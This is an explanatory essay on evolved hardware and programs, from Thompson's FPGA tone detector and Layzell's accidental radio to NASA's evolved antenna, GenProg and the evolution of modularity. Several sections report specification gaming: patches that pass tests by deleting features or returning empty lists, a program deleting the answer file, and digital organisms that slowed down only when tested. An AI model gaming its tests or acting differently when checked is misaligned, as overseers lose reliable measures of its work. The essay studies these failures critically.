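To test whether the circuit relied on one particular patch of silicon, Thompson loaded the whole final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. The score was based on voltage, so this does not mean that the circuit got 7% of the tones wrong. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region, and after 100 more generations there, the search had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly. Thompson and Layzell later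 loaded the final circuit onto another chip of the same model and found that it performed worse, but they did not report by how much.

The circuit did depend on temperature and on the individual chip, but measurements show that its performance deteriorated gradually as these changed. In one respect this is gentler than a conventional digital circuit, which usually works unchanged up to its thermal limit and then fails abruptly. Popular versions of the story often say that the evolved circuit failed completely anywhere else. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, says that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory and exploited manufacturing peculiarities of the particular chip.

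For an engineer, gradual deterioration is still a defect, because nobody can sell a chip design that needs another 100 generations of evolution for each copy. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at once, chosen from different production batches and kept at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. He later built a controlled environment of this kind, which he called the Evolvatron, according to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021). *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020) applied the same principle within one chip, evolving circuits that worked in several areas of it. Designers can therefore select for this kind of robustness, but only for the conditions they think to include.

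### What the later analysis explained

In 1999 Thompson and Layzell published a detailed study of how the tone detector worked. They first treated all of its cells as ordinary logic gates, which gave them a circuit diagram in three parts. Part A contained loops, in which a signal can feed back and affect itself. Part B connected A to part C, which held the output.

Many of the gates were of types such as AND, whose output is 0 whenever one input is 0, whatever the other input does. As a result, a high input to the circuit forced gate after gate to a fixed value and broke every loop in A and B. Together with measurements at the output, this gave the following cycle:

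1. The input goes high. Within 20 nanoseconds all the gates in A and B settle to fixed values, while C goes on holding the previous output.
2. Nothing changes for the rest of the high half of the wave, which lasts 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone and 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone.
3. The input goes low and releases the loops. A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on how long the input was high.
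4. B and C turn the difference, which shows up in the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation, into a high or low output. The output settles within about 200 nanoseconds of the fall in the input and stays there, even though other parts of the circuit continue to oscillate.

The circuit measures the length of a single high pulse rather than detecting a frequency. Thompson and Layzell found that it responded correctly to one isolated pulse, although it had never been tested on one during evolution. The length of the low pulses made no difference.

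Puzzlingly, the behaviour of A at step 3 depends on the length of a pulse during which, as far as anyone could tell, the circuit was inactive. Thompson and Layzell found that power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. The rerouting sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour they were trying to observe, but for every loop they managed to watch at least one signal while the circuit still worked. In case very short pulses were circulating unseen, they designed a small detector using two spare cells, and it detected none.

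Simulation did not reveal the cause either. The researchers tried many combinations of delays and stray capacitances (unintended charge storage between neighbouring conductors), but the simulated circuit never distinguished the tones. They then built the circuit from separate small chips, copying the way the FPGA implements its gates and the relative delays between them, but this version also failed. The original circuit evidently depended on some physical property of the FPGA that neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit reproduced.

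Thompson and Layzell learned more from the circuit's ancestors. They went back through the run to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the length of the pulse. The output of its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. Yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutation had changed only details such as which neighbour supplied an input that the cell did not use, so an engineer who looked only at the logic would have expected it to have no effect.

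This history led them to look for the same pair of oscillations in the final circuit. They found the pair in A and could then explain most of what followed. They simulated how B and C derive a steady output from A's first oscillations, and found that the delays on the connections from A to B and C were crucial. The unconnected cells all lay beside the path of those signals or formed part of it. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping those cells on the chip, so the cells apparently fine-tuned the timing.

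The researchers could not say what physical effect recorded the length of the pulse. They ruled out beats between fast oscillations (which Thompson's earlier simulated circuit used), heating of the chip by its own activity, and gates lingering between 0 and 1. They guessed that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. How the circuit measures time is the part that remains unknown, so the common claim that nobody knows how it works is too strong.

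Despite this gap, Thompson and Layzell concluded that the tone detector was highly unlikely to misbehave in the long term because of its own internal dynamics. Some circuits work well for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour in this way, which a five-second fitness test would never detect. In the tone detector, however, every high half of the input wave resets the gates to the same fixed state, so trouble cannot build up in the loops from one cycle to the next. Salon wrote in 2004 that evolutionary designers must trust the entire design process. Thompson and Layzell replaced some of that trust with an argument about the finished circuit. Their argument is weaker for the unidentified timing effect, which by definition persists through the reset, and it does not cover ageing or changes in temperature.

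### An oscillator that was a radio receiver

Test equipment cannot reach the inside of an FPGA, which had been part of the difficulty. Layzell therefore built the evolvable motherboard, a grid of programmable switches into which researchers plug components of their choice. He used ten transistors and set out to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors.

A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, and when Layzell rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. So he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was pure noise. As Bird and Layzell reported in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* in 2002, the score for any frequency f above 60 Hz was:

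a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the amplitude of the output, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target. At 60 Hz or below, only the amplitude counted, so circuits could not score for frequency by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the mains supply.

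In this experiment, the one Salon described, ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other high-scoring circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating stably themselves. The signals stayed steady long enough to pass a two-millisecond test. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as the aerial and led to an open switch, whose very high resistance made the circuits so sensitive that the output voltage of many of them rose when somebody brought a hand near.

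Layzell had blocked oscillation from the mains, but he had not thought of the computers as another outside source. The fitness function could not distinguish a signal that the circuit generated from one that it received. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what its author intended. It was easy to detect by looking at the output on an oscilloscope.

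Other circuits on the motherboard also depended on their surroundings. In earlier experiments, some used the oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts and stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. One oscillator stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When Layzell reloaded the circuit, it worked with the iron on or off, but only if he set the programmable switches in their original order, perhaps because that order left a particular charge somewhere in the circuit.

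Even the successful oscillators were hard to explain, although the motherboard was meant to make analysis easier. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. In simulation, the circuit did not oscillate even with all the stray capacitance the researchers expected. They suspected the programmable switches, which are themselves semiconductor devices and have internal circuits the researchers could not probe.

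Bird and Layzell nevertheless regarded the radio as a different kind of success, because the search had produced a new sense organ that no one had specified. They knew of only one earlier device like it. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron salt solution, where metal threads grew between electrodes and dissolved if no current flowed through them. He rewarded good responses with more current, and in about half a day the threads had formed an "ear" that could tell 50 Hz from 100 Hz. Bird and Layzell argue that an ordinary simulation could not produce a new sense organ in practice, because its programmer must decide beforehand which features of the world can affect the circuit. They accept that an unconstrained search makes circuits harder to understand, because constraining it would rule out discoveries like the radio.

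### Why the work stopped, and what restarted it

Experiments that evolved an FPGA's configuration bits directly became rare after about 2000. Whitley and colleagues attribute this mainly to Xilinx discontinuing its XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiments. Xilinx had published the format of the series' configuration files, so researchers knew exactly which bit controlled which switch. Manufacturers of later chips kept their formats secret and often encrypted the files, for cost and security reasons. Earlier retrospectives had instead stressed that the experiments were hard to scale up and that testing each circuit took too long.

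The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens once a documented chip becomes available again. One did in about 2015, when Clifford Wolf and Mathias Lasser reverse-engineered the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA. Whitley and colleagues used 96 of its cells to evolve two kinds of clockless circuit. One maximised the swings in its output voltage. The other produced pulses at a target frequency, which the search reached in about 75 generations, although the finished circuit's frequency drifted from it by up to 100 Hz.

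Their pulse circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's tone detector. On two other chips of the same model it gave no output, and on a third it ran at about 30 kHz with a different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to zero, and normal behaviour returned once the chip cooled. The popular account of Thompson's circuit would fit this one fairly well. Some of the variation comes from the chips rather than from evolution, because the frequency of a simple oscillator that the researchers designed by hand also varied across four chips, from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, although this spread was only about 6% and the oscillator worked on all four.

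*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a replication of Thompson's experiment that evolved a tone discriminator on an iCE40, using a method that allowed over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than previous approaches. The paper attributes the long gap to undocumented formats and describes earlier attempts on modern chips as promising but limited to very basic tasks.

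These results support the view that access to a suitable chip was an obstacle, since work resumed once researchers had one. The experience of Garvie and colleagues also supports it. They used an array of 256 configurable transistors instead of an FPGA, and evolved circuits that used a poor-quality camera to steer a small robot towards a goal that could not be seen from most of the arena. They report that commercial analogue arrays had too few cells and gave too little low-level access for such work, and that most research arrays were over a decade old and depended on outdated software.

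The revival has made less progress on the objection about scale. The tone discriminator of 2022 repeats a task from 1996, and Whitley and colleagues used about as many cells as Thompson had. A full description of their 96 cells would take almost 83,000 bits, which they considered far too many to search in a reasonable time, so they restricted the connections and functions that the search could use. They also could not speed up the search by testing candidates on several chips at once, because scores from different chips are not comparable when circuits exploit each chip's peculiarities.

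Faster loading solves only part of the problem. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, found that removing unnecessary data from the configuration files would save more than 11 hours in an experiment with 250,000 reconfigurations. Thompson's run needed that many tests, but playing the tones took about two weeks, and faster loading would not shorten that time. The saving would matter more for high-speed signals. Thompson had already suggested these as a better target because a circuit can process many of them in a fraction of a second.

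On this evidence, the withdrawal of the XC6200 explains why this line of research stopped when it did, but not why its circuits stayed small. Answering the scaling objection convincingly would require evolving a circuit for a clearly harder task on many more cells. Whitley and colleagues also acknowledge a commercial reason. Industry needs designs that work on every copy of a device, and evolution in simulation suits that better than evolution on one particular chip.

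Other researchers also used FPGAs but limited what evolution could change. In *Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers*, Lanchares, Garnica and colleagues (2024) describe a digital filter for particle detectors whose structure was designed entirely by people. When radiation damages the sensor, an evolutionary algorithm on the chip readjusts four numbers totalling 40 bits. In 150 runs from random starting values, it found the best setting every time, in about four seconds on average. Engineers can explain the filter whatever values the search chooses, because they wrote the equations that use those numbers. However, the search can only find filters of the same kind.

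## Evolved designs and programs, and how they were tested, 1999 to 2026

Unlike Thompson's tone detector, most evolved designs do not depend on one particular chip. Researchers usually evolve them in a simulator, or evolve software, so the result should work on any copy of the hardware. However, the search still optimises only what its test measures. The strongest tests have been proofs that cover every possible input, while some of the weakest checked only that a program had exited normally.

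### Breeding program trees

Genetic programming is an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are programs. John Koza of Stanford University, who did much to establish the method, usually represented a program as a tree. Each junction in the tree is an operation on what lies below it, and each branch ends in an input or a constant. The tree for x × (x + 1) has × at the top, x and + below it, and another x and a 1 below the +.

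Suppose someone knows four values of an unknown formula and wants a program that reproduces them. A program's score is its total error, so lower is better.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | |
| Parent A: x × x | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Parent B: x + 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Crossover picks a random point in each tree and swaps everything from that point down. Each of these trees has three points, so nine swaps are possible. Two of them replace an x in A with the whole of B, giving x × (x + 1). A third replaces the 1 in B with the whole of A, giving x + x × x. Both formulas equal x² + x and have no error, so these three swaps solve the problem. Both are longer than their parents, whereas Thompson's genotypes had a fixed length.

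The formula x² + x gets the same score with x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) added, because the extra term is zero at all four test values. At x = 4, however, the term adds 24, and the program outputs 44 instead of 20. Most random swaps in larger programs do damage, which is one reason recent systems such as AlphaEvolve have a language model propose the changes.

Koza's group evolved circuits using trees of operations that build a circuit step by step. The operations start from something very simple, often a single wire, and insert components or make connections. A standard circuit simulator then calculates how the finished circuit behaves. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) gives the example of a low-pass filter, which passes low-frequency signals and blocks high-frequency ones. The best circuit in the starting population had a single working part, a capacitor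 between the signal line and ground. Capacitors pass high frequencies more easily than low ones, so this one diverted some of the unwanted signal to ground and earned partial credit.

The final circuit was a ladder with seven rungs. Each rung had the same kind of capacitor, and the signal line at each rung had an inductor, which impedes fast signals. The circuit met the full specification, and it would have infringed George Campbell's 1917 patent because the two designs were so similar. An engineer can understand this circuit at a glance. Koza says such results are readable because he used components and formats that engineers already use, and he expects this readability to make engineers trust the results more.

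### What "human-competitive" measures

Koza and his colleagues wanted a standard for success that did not depend on the opinion of other researchers in their own field. They discussed eight criteria in a book of 1999, and a result is "human-competitive" if it meets any one of them:

- It matches a past patented invention, improves on one, or would qualify for a patent today.
- It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new when it published it.
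- It equals or beats an entry in an archive that an internationally recognised panel of experts maintains.
- It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of how it came about.
- It equals or beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made steady progress.
- It equals or beats something that its field considered an achievement at the time of discovery.
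- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It wins, or holds its own in, a regulated competition against people or programs that people wrote.

By 2010 Koza had counted 76 such results from genetic programming. Of these, 31 involved patents, and two were new inventions for which his group received a US patent in 2005. Both inventions concern industrial controllers, which keep a quantity such as speed at a set value. They came from runs of almost 29 days on 1,000 networked processors.

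The criteria compare a finished result with something people have done. According to *Definition of “Human-Competitive”*, a result cannot qualify merely because researchers in machine intelligence find it interesting. The standard can still be low. Several criteria refer to the time of the original discovery, so matching a patent from 1917 counts. A football program qualified by finishing in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup, a robot football competition.

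The criteria also do not require anyone to explain the result, or to test it beyond the conditions in which it succeeded. They do not measure how often a method succeeds. *Use Of Genetic Programming For Automatic Synthesis Of Post-2000 Patented Analog Electrical Circuits* (Streeter, Keane and Koza, 2003) describes browsing recent patents and then evolving circuits that duplicated the functions of five of them. Koza later counted six. Because the researchers chose the patents, these successes do not show what share of recent patents the method could match.

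Only one of the six circuits infringed the patent it was meant to match. Some of the others used the same principle in a different arrangement, and some did not resemble the original at all. Koza points out that a specification usually has many solutions, and that a fitness function leaves out some of what the inventor considered, consciously or not. If the inventor cared about manufacturing cost, for instance, and the fitness function doesn't include it, an evolved circuit may match the patented one on every measured property and still be worse for the purpose.

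### Evolved analogue circuits in 2026

Koza expected more results as computers became cheaper. He estimated that his group's computing effort rose about 130,000-fold between 1987 and 2002, while its results progressed from toy problems to patentable inventions. He calculated that an 80-hour run would take about 48 minutes a decade later.

A recent system only partly supports this forecast. In *SPECS*, Gençer, Uhlich and colleagues (2026) evolved analogue circuits whose output voltage is the square, cube, square root or cube root of the input voltage. Koza's own list includes circuits from 1997 for all four functions. Researchers still use them as a benchmark, and Gençer and colleagues describe choosing a circuit's layout, as opposed to its component values, as a largely open problem.

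Their algorithm starts with one-component circuits. Mutations add or delete a component, split a junction in two, or move a connection, and rules keep loose wires out of the circuit where possible. The algorithm also groups similar designs, so that a new layout competes mainly within its group while the search is still adjusting the layout's component values. This helps the search avoid the kind of dead ends Hillis ran into.

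A circuit succeeds if, at all 21 test voltages, its simulated output is within 5% of the largest value it should ever produce. ACID-MGE, the strongest competing method, evolves circuits using grammar-like rules. Each method had 50 runs per task, with three million simulations per run.

| Function | Successful runs, SPECS | Successful runs, ACID-MGE |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% | 84% |
| Square root | 90% | 66% |
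| Cube | 92% | 84% |
| Cube root | 100% | 22% |

SPECS mainly improves reliability, since the best single circuits from the two methods perform similarly on several tasks. The researchers chose its main settings by trying 64 combinations on these same four tasks. This probably makes its results look somewhat better than they should, but tuning seems unlikely to explain the whole difference on cube roots. The researchers did not compare the circuits with human designs.

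The test is also fairly lenient near zero. For squaring, the largest correct output is 62.5 millivolts, so the permitted error is about 3.1 millivolts everywhere. A circuit that always outputs zero would fail the whole test but pass at five of the 21 points, and a successful circuit could still have large relative errors for small inputs. The simulations used one fixed setup with default transistor models, so the score did not reward circuits for tolerating variation between real components. It did not reward small circuits either, and the best ones had 45 to 49 components, just under the limit of 50.

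### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) gave an evolved design a much harder test, because engineers had to build it, measure it and rely on it in orbit. ST5 had three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kilograms, with one antenna on top and another underneath. Linden, Hornby and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center and elsewhere evolved an antenna for the mission.

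The antenna had to fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide and weigh under 165 grams. At every angle between 40° and 80° from its axis, its gain had to be at least 0 dBic, meaning a signal at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. Its voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR) had to stay below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 MHz and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency of about 7,209 MHz. This ratio is 1 when all the power passes into the antenna and rises as more of it bounces back.

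The genotype was a tree of drawing instructions. One instruction adds a straight piece of wire of a given length, and three others turn the drawing direction about the x, y or z axis. The program starts with a 0.4 cm feed wire and follows the tree to build one arm. It then copies the arm three times, at 90° intervals, to make a four-armed antenna. A simulator calculates the gain in 5° steps, and the algorithm minimises

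F = VSWR score × gain error × gain outliers

The last factor depends on how many sampled directions fall below the minimum gain. Because the factors are multiplied, a good score on one cannot easily make up for a poor score on another. The VSWR score penalizes antennas heavily if they fail the requirement, less if they only just meet it, and not at all if the ratio is below 1.1, where further improvement is of little use.

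*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a summary of a NASA document, adds that the team also used a second algorithm, with a different encoding and fitness function, and built the best antenna that each algorithm produced. An antenna from this first round was undergoing flight tests when the mission moved to a much lower orbit. In the new orbit, the satellites also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic closer to the axis, between 0° and 40°.

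The first design could not provide this. Four identical arms cancel one another's signals along the axis, so every such antenna has a blind spot there. The engineers recognised the problem from the symmetry and changed the encoding to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, because branching wires had been hard to make accurately. The satellites spun about 40 times a minute, so the engineers replaced the outlier factor with one that rewarded even gain all the way round.

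The new gain score penalized any shortfall from a target, which in most directions was 2 dBic, leaving a margin above the required minimum of 0. A gain of 1 dBic incurred a penalty of 1. Below 0 dBic the penalty rose three times as fast, so a gain of −1 dBic incurred a penalty of 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The algorithm then weighted the penalties by angle and added them up. Within a month of the change of orbit, the team had evolved a new antenna and built a prototype. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed in a test chamber that it met the requirements.

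Jason Lohn, a member of the team, says in SpaceRef's *‘Borg’ Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna* that the team told the program what performance the antenna should have. The team also chose the general type of antenna, noticed when that type could no longer work, and excluded shapes that the workshop could not make.

A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission, a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound in a spiral. On a mock-up of the satellite, two helices were 38% efficient, one helix with one evolved antenna was 80% efficient, and two evolved antennas were 93% efficient. Linden and colleagues estimated that the evolved antenna took about three person-months of work and the helix about five. These differences are large, but the comparison is with only one contractor's design, so it doesn't rule out that a human could have designed a better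 antenna.

The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 with the evolved design as one of their antennas. If the other was a helix, the 80% figure is closer to the configuration that flew. According to Linden and colleagues, the evolved antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

The antenna is a short, irregularly bent wire that looks like an unfolded paper clip, and the team thought expert designers would have been unlikely to produce it. Engineers can't explain why those particular bends work by pointing to a textbook shape. They could still predict the antenna's behaviour well, because the simulator applies the same electromagnetic laws to any wire. They could also test nearly everything that mattered by measuring the antenna across the relevant angles and frequencies, because it has no memory and runs no program.

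### Proving an evolved circuit correct

Sekanina wrote in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem* (2005) that evolution can produce a system that meets its specification even though people generally do not understand how or why it computes. Engineers cannot test a large digital circuit on every possible input, but in 2011 Zdeněk Vašíček and Sekanina, at Brno University of Technology, showed how to prove an evolved circuit correct without first understanding it.

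They began with a working logic circuit and used evolution to make it smaller. Each mutated candidate had to remain equivalent to the original, meaning that it gave the same outputs for every possible input. To check this, their program fed the same inputs to both circuits and compared each pair of outputs with an XOR gate. It then combined the results with OR gates, so that the final output was 1 whenever the two circuits' outputs differed. A satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, searched for an input that would make the final output 1. If it proved that none existed, the circuits were equivalent.

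XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, is a small example. The most direct circuit for it uses five gates: two NOTs, two ANDs and an OR. Suppose mutation eventually produces the three-gate version made from OR, NAND and AND. The solver proves that the two circuits give the same output for every input, and the search keeps the smaller one. If another mutation then leaves only the OR gate, the solver finds that the circuits disagree when both inputs are 1, and the search rejects the candidate even though it is smaller.

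Anyone could check those four input combinations by hand. For larger circuits, the solver uses deduction to rule out large groups of combinations at once instead of trying each one. This can still take exponentially long in the worst case, but the comparison is usually much easier because a mutated circuit shares most of its gates with the original.

On a standard set of benchmark circuits, with up to tens of inputs and thousands of gates, the evolved versions had on average 37.8% fewer gates than the versions produced by SIS, a conventional design program. SIS was an academic tool from the early 1990s, so this result does not show an advantage over the best commercial software. A circuit with fewer gates is not necessarily faster.

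The proof shows only that the evolved circuit matches the original, so any fault in the original will also be in the evolved copy. It also covers only the logic, which was not enough to determine how Thompson's tone detector behaved. Within those limits, engineers can know what an evolved circuit will output for every input, even if nobody has worked out why its gates are arranged as they are.

### Repairs that passed the tests

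Programmers seldom have a complete specification for ordinary software, so they rely on tests. GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues introduced in 2009, repaired bugs with genetic programming, using tests to check the repairs. It won a gold award for human-competitive results that year.

GenProg takes a program, a set of tests it passes, and at least one test it fails because of the bug. It concentrates its changes on the statements that run during the failing test. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts one copied from elsewhere in the same program, or swaps two statements. The fitness function counts the tests each variant passes and gives extra weight to those the original program failed. The search stops when a variant passes every test, and GenProg then removes any unnecessary edits.

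In 2012 the team reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in widely used C programs, using about $8 of rented computing per repair. Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined the patches in 2015. They called a patch plausible if it really gave the right output on every test, and correct if it also fixed the underlying bug. GenProg had produced plausible patches for 18 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for two.

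The fall from 55 to 18 came from errors in the testing scripts, some of which checked that a program had exited normally but did not check its output. The fall from 18 to 2 came from the tests, which covered too little of what the programs were supposed to do. Most of the plausible patches simply removed functionality. If a feature crashes on a certain input, deleting the feature stops the crash, and the program still passes the tests unless one of them checks that the feature works. Some patches also introduced security vulnerabilities.

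Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a repair program that could only remove functionality. It produced plausible patches for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for three. GenProg's richer evolutionary search therefore did no better than systematic deletion on this set.

A deleted statement is one of the easiest program changes to read, and Qi's group could tell by reading the patches that most were wrong. The search favored patches that passed the tests, but a patch could pass without doing what the programmers wanted. In the terms used for Sengupta's chips, this was a failure of control even though explanation was easy.

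### What collections of anecdotes can show

Layzell's evolved radio is one of many examples of specification gaming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 journal article by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, includes two from software. In one, GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The evolved version passed by always returning an empty list, which counted as sorted. In the other, programs were scored on how closely their output matched a file of correct answers. One program deleted the file, and the scoring code then gave it and the other candidates perfect scores.

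In a third case, Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy themselves faster. His system measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that had sped up, but copying rates still rose. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He switched to random inputs like those in the main environment. Organisms then evolved that used the random numbers to perform the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some passed each test. Ofria solved the problem by monitoring copying rates in the main environment.

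The test selected for organisms that happened to copy slowly during it and quickly elsewhere, without any organism needing to know that it was being tested. Using the same test repeatedly during the search can therefore make it a worse guide to how an evolved system behaves outside the test.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Lehman and Clune, extends the collection to machine learning in general. It contains 26 anecdotes from work by more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts from the scientists involved, and the others come from interviews and publications. In one anecdote, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game that made it appear to have succeeded.

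Some of the anecdotes are about successes. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, which had learned partly by playing against itself, made a move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was with the team in Seoul, recalls that professionals thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the move is now part of accepted Go knowledge. The main difference from the empty list is that AlphaGo was scored on exactly what its designers wanted, winning at Go, so they welcomed an unexpected way of doing it.

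The sequel concludes that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". The anecdotes show that such behaviour occurs with several quite different methods, and that similar scoring mistakes keep producing it. Anyone designing a test can check it for these known mistakes. But the anecdotes cannot show how common the behaviour is, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing surprising happened.

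The selection of cases probably distorts the picture in both directions. People remember and retell striking cases, which makes gaming look more common than it is. But an exploit that nobody notices goes unreported, and three years passed before Qi's group published its re-examination of the GenProg patches. Dharna and colleagues also mostly leave out staged tests of whether a system will deceive or manipulate people, because they wanted behaviour that had emerged during other work. This makes the cases more natural, but researchers can count how often a behaviour occurs most easily in staged tests.

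Accounts can also become less accurate as they are retold, as happened with Thompson's circuit. The sequel tried to reduce this problem by checking the historical record and getting details from the researchers themselves.

Estimating how often an outcome occurs requires a complete set of attempts, including the unremarkable ones. Layzell counted the genuine oscillators among all his runs, and Qi's group examined the patches for a fixed list of 105 bugs. Both studies therefore provide rates, though each rate applies only to a particular search and set of tests.

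## Why evolved structures are often hard to read, and when they are not

Evolutionary search produced both the tangled layout of Thompson's tone detector and Koza's ladder filter, which an engineer can understand at a glance. It can also produce source code that programmers find easy to follow. Researchers have looked for the conditions that determine whether people can read an evolved design, mostly by studying modularity, the division of a system into parts with many connections inside each part and few between parts.

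### Measuring modularity

The usual measure is Q, which the physicist Mark Newman helped to develop. It treats a system as a network of nodes and connections, divides the nodes into modules, and adds up this quantity for every module:

(I / L) − (D / 2L)²

L is the number of connections in the whole network, and I is the number entirely inside the module. Each connection has two ends, and D is the number of ends attached to the module's nodes. The first term is the share of connections inside the module, and the second is the share expected if the ends were paired at random.

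Suppose six nodes form two triangles joined by one connection. There are seven connections and 14 ends. Each triangle has three internal connections and seven ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and Q is about 0.36. If the seven connections instead form a hexagon with one connection across the middle, the best division is into a group of four nodes and a pair, and Q is only 0.12.

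A network's score is the Q of its best division. Even a random network usually has some division that scores above zero, and scores also depend on a network's size and density, so they are best compared between networks that are similar in both. Q depends only on the wiring, so two networks with the same connections have the same Q even if their nodes do different things.

### Goals that keep changing

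In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute of Science evolved circuits made of NAND gates. The circuits had four inputs, and the goal was

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits to compute (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w). An engineer would build one XOR circuit for x and y, another for z and w, and combine their outputs. With the goal fixed, evolution found circuits that worked but mixed the two halves together. Kashtan and Alon then switched the AND in the goal to OR and back, changing it every 20 generations, and the circuits evolved a separate module for each XOR. A first solution to the fixed goal typically took thousands of generations, but the modular circuits could adapt to a switch within a few, because only the part that combined the two modules had to change.

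A fixed goal can also destroy modularity that is already there. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007), by Alon, Kashtan and Merav Parter, says that a network that starts out modular quickly evolves connections that raise its fitness but lower its modularity.

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. An example with two numbers shows how changing goals can remove unwanted connections. Suppose a part computes ax + by, where x comes from its own half of the problem and y from the other half. The first goal is met whenever a + b = 1, and the second whenever a − b = 1. Infinitely many pairs meet the first goal, including a = 0.5, b = 0.5 and a = 3, b = −2, and nearly all of them make the part depend on y. Only a = 1, b =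 0 meets both goals. If the search has settled on a = 0.5, b = 0.5 when the goal changes, the nearest solution to the new goal is a = 1, b = 0, which removes the connection to y. Because these values meet both goals, later switches between the goals create no pressure to restore it.

Changing goals do not always increase modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated hosts and parasites whose targets alternated. Modularity did not increase under any settings, even in a version where only half of the relevant genes affected the contest. Changing goals are not always necessary either. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), Espinosa-Soto and Wagner obtained modular gene networks by requiring one genotype to gain new patterns of gene activity while keeping its old ones.

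Whether evolution produces modular structure also depends on the kind of mutation. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, goals with separate parts led to modular structure when mutations multiplied a connection's strength by a random number, but not when they added a random number to it. A connection of strength 0.01 stays weak if a mutation multiplies it by 1.5, but becomes strong if a mutation adds 0.5.

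The evidence from nature is disputed. Parter, Kashtan and Alon reported that bacteria from more variable habitats had more modular metabolic networks. In 2013, *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* re-examined the question with newer data and did not confirm that habitat was the cause. The simulations can still guide engineers, who can choose their own goals but need a problem that can be varied in the right way.

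### Charging for connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved modular networks without changing the goal. They penalized connections, which a brain has to grow, maintain and supply with energy.

The networks had eight inputs, one for each pixel of a small artificial retina, with four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and a network had to detect whether both sides contained one. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted 25,000 generations. In 50 runs, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. In another 50, selection also favoured a low connection cost, which was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Performance mattered more, because cost entered into selection only 25% of the time.

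| | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with nodes that solved each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
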